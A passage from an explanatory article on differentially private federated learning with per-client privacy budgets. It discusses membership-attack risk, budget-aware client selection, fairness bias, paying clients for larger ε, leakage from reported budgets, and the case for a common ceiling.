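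In one calculation by Kaiser and colleagues, the highest possible accuracy of a membership attack on records with ε = 8 ranged from about 58% to 70%, and it was highest when the other records had small budgets. In a test on credit-card data, 62% of the targeted records became easier to detect as the budgets of all the other records fell from 32 to 4. Four hospitals that agree to ask for strong privacy could therefore put a fifth hospital's patients at greater risk. Kaiser and colleagues used a δ of 10⁻¹² to make the effect easier to measure, and it would be smaller at a more usual δ.

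Noise scaling largely avoids this problem because each client's trade-off curve depends on the ratio of the noise to that client's clipping norm. A practitioner who prefers sampling can limit how far each client's curve departs from the curve it would have under a common budget, as Kaiser and colleagues propose.

### Selecting clients by their budgets

If clients don't trust the server, they can each add enough noise for their own budget. Some updates are then much noisier than others, and a server that selects clients without regard to their budgets will average in a lot of noise. In *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, the server collects each client's budget and dataset size before training, then calculates how often to select each client.

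A client that takes part in more rounds must add more noise to each one to stay within its budget. Over the whole run, the noise variance it contributes is therefore proportional to p²/ε², where p is its share of the selections. With two clients at ε = 0.5 and ε = 10, changing the shares from 50:50 to 10:90 cuts the total noise variance by a factor of about 21. With ε = 2 and ε = 8, the same change cuts it by a factor of only about 4.

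The study's accuracy gains on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and ten selections per round, showed a similar pattern. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points when 30% of the budgets were around 0.5 and the rest around 10, and by about four when 30% were around 2 and the rest around 8. The share of strict clients was the same in both cases, so the size of the gain seems to depend mainly on how strict they were.

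Even with the larger gain, accuracy was only about 32%, compared with less than 23% for the other methods. Those methods selected clients by dataset size or by how badly the model fitted their data, and ignored the clients' privacy budgets. The experiment therefore shows that a server should use the budgets if it has them, but not that this selection rule is the best way to use them.

### What if clients with large budgets have different data?

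Selecting relaxed clients more often makes the model fit their data more closely. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its error is w² on the strict clients' data and (w − 1)² on the relaxed clients' data. With equal influence, training settles at w = 0.5. If the relaxed clients have three times as much influence, it settles at w = 0.75, where the strict clients' error is nine times the relaxed clients'.

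*The Power of Bias* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on the model's error with separate terms for skew, biased selection and privacy noise. More rounds shrink the skew term, but with Gaussian noise the other two remain however long training lasts. If all clients have similar data, biased selection does no harm. With equal dataset sizes and the same δ, the best rule is then to select clients in proportion to ε², so phone B, with three times phone A's ε, would take part nine times as often. If the data differs, the server should select clients more evenly. To find out how evenly, Ma and colleagues have clients report noisy error values in the first ten of 200 rounds, which uses some of their privacy budgets.

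The bias is most worrying when people choose small budgets because of what their data contains. *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (2025) gives the example of people sharing their body weight, where those with very high or very low weights may want more privacy. It argues that the usual definition of individual budgets has fundamental limitations in such cases. *Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated* (Chaudhuri and Courtade, 2024) develops methods for estimating averages and frequencies from such data, but training a neural network is harder.

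Suppose 10% of patients have a rare disease and choose ε = 1, while everyone else chooses ε = 3. If influence is proportional to ε, the patients with the disease have 3.6% of the total influence. If it is proportional to ε², they have 1.2%. Small groups already tend to lose accuracy from privacy noise, and this would add to that loss.

The reported gains don't account for a link between a client's data and its budget. Boenisch and colleagues assigned most budgets at random, and the CIFAR-10 selection study drew them from fixed distributions regardless of each client's data. Gains are likely to be smaller, with possible losses for some groups, when the clients with sensitive data also have small budgets.

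### Paying clients for larger budgets

An organisation can also pay clients to accept a larger ε. In *JSAM*, Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026) propose a scheme in which each client reports how much compensation it needs per unit of ε. The server then decides each client's budget, how often to select that client and how much to pay it. Clients might exaggerate to get more money, so the payments have to make truthful reporting their best strategy.

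For example, suppose the server offers each client a choice of $2 for ε = 1 or $3 for ε = 2. A client whose privacy loss costs it $0.50 per unit of ε gains $1.50 from the first offer and $2 from the second, so it chooses the second. A client with a cost of $1.50 per unit gains $0.50 from the first and nothing from the second, so it chooses the first. A client with a cost of $3 per unit would lose from either offer, so it declines both. The server has to pay clients with low costs more than the minimum they would accept, because otherwise they would have a reason to overstate their costs.

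To save money, the server selects the cheapest client most often, gives most of the other affordable clients an equal chance and excludes the most expensive ones. The same researchers had found that every client should keep some chance of selection when there are no payments.

In simulations with 100 clients, the scheme was up to 15% more accurate than methods that pay everyone to take part. The advantage disappeared when the server had a large payment budget. On evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data, both approaches then reached about 77% accuracy. Xu and colleagues leave fairness, in both payment and selection, to future work.

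One objection is that a client who accepts a low price may still have a lot to lose. Someone who urgently needs money may accept $3 for a budget that a wealthier person with the same diagnosis would refuse. The scheme doesn't distinguish financial need from indifference to privacy, so it may give the largest budgets to the clients who most need the money. It also assumes that the harm to a client is proportional to ε, but each extra unit of ε multiplies the limit on an attacker's odds by about 2.7, so the second unit can do much more harm than the first.

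A reported price or budget can itself reveal private information. Boenisch and colleagues note that people in a medical dataset may choose stronger protection to hide that they have cancer. They consider this a minor problem when the organisation that trains the model already holds the data. But in a federation the server doesn't hold the data, so each client's choice gives it new information.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and 60% of those who have it choose the smallest budget, compared with 20% of everyone else. If the server can see that a patient chose the smallest budget, the estimated probability that the patient has the disease rises from 10% to 25% before training begins. This triples the odds, the most that a separate release with ε = 1.1 and δ = 0 would allow. Randomising the assigned budgets would hide the choice, but some patients who asked for strong protection would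 then get weak protection.

### The case for a common ceiling

These problems are a good reason for the practitioner to set one ceiling for everyone. Few people can judge what ε = 3 means for them, and an organisation that wants an accurate model has a reason to nudge them towards larger values. Even Boenisch and colleagues, who favour individual budgets, suggest offering only levels such as high, medium and low, with a body such as an ethics committee setting the ε for each level. If everyone has the same budget, nobody's choice of budget can reveal a diagnosis, and no group of clients can raise another's risk by changing its own budget.

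A common ceiling can be looser than the strictest budget anyone might request. The practitioner can derive it from a security target that protects the most sensitive clients, using a risk profile that covers every plausible prior. If that gives ε = 3, the relevant baseline in Lange and colleagues' results is the row in which everyone has the largest budget. Compared with that baseline, individual budgets reduce accuracy on the digits from 95.1% to 94.6% or 93.5%. They improve accuracy only when compared with giving everyone the smallest budget.

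The main argument against a common ceiling is that cautious clients may refuse to take part, and their absence biases the model. The practitioner can reduce this risk by letting each client choose any epsilon up to the ceiling. Different budgets are easier to justify when the reason for them is already public, such as a clinic's specialty, because they then reveal nothing new.

With client-level privacy, a client can lower its own ε without telling the server. If it clips its updates to half the common norm, the same noise is twice as large relative to those updates, and its ε falls by roughly half. Under secure aggregation, the server can't tell which clients have done this.
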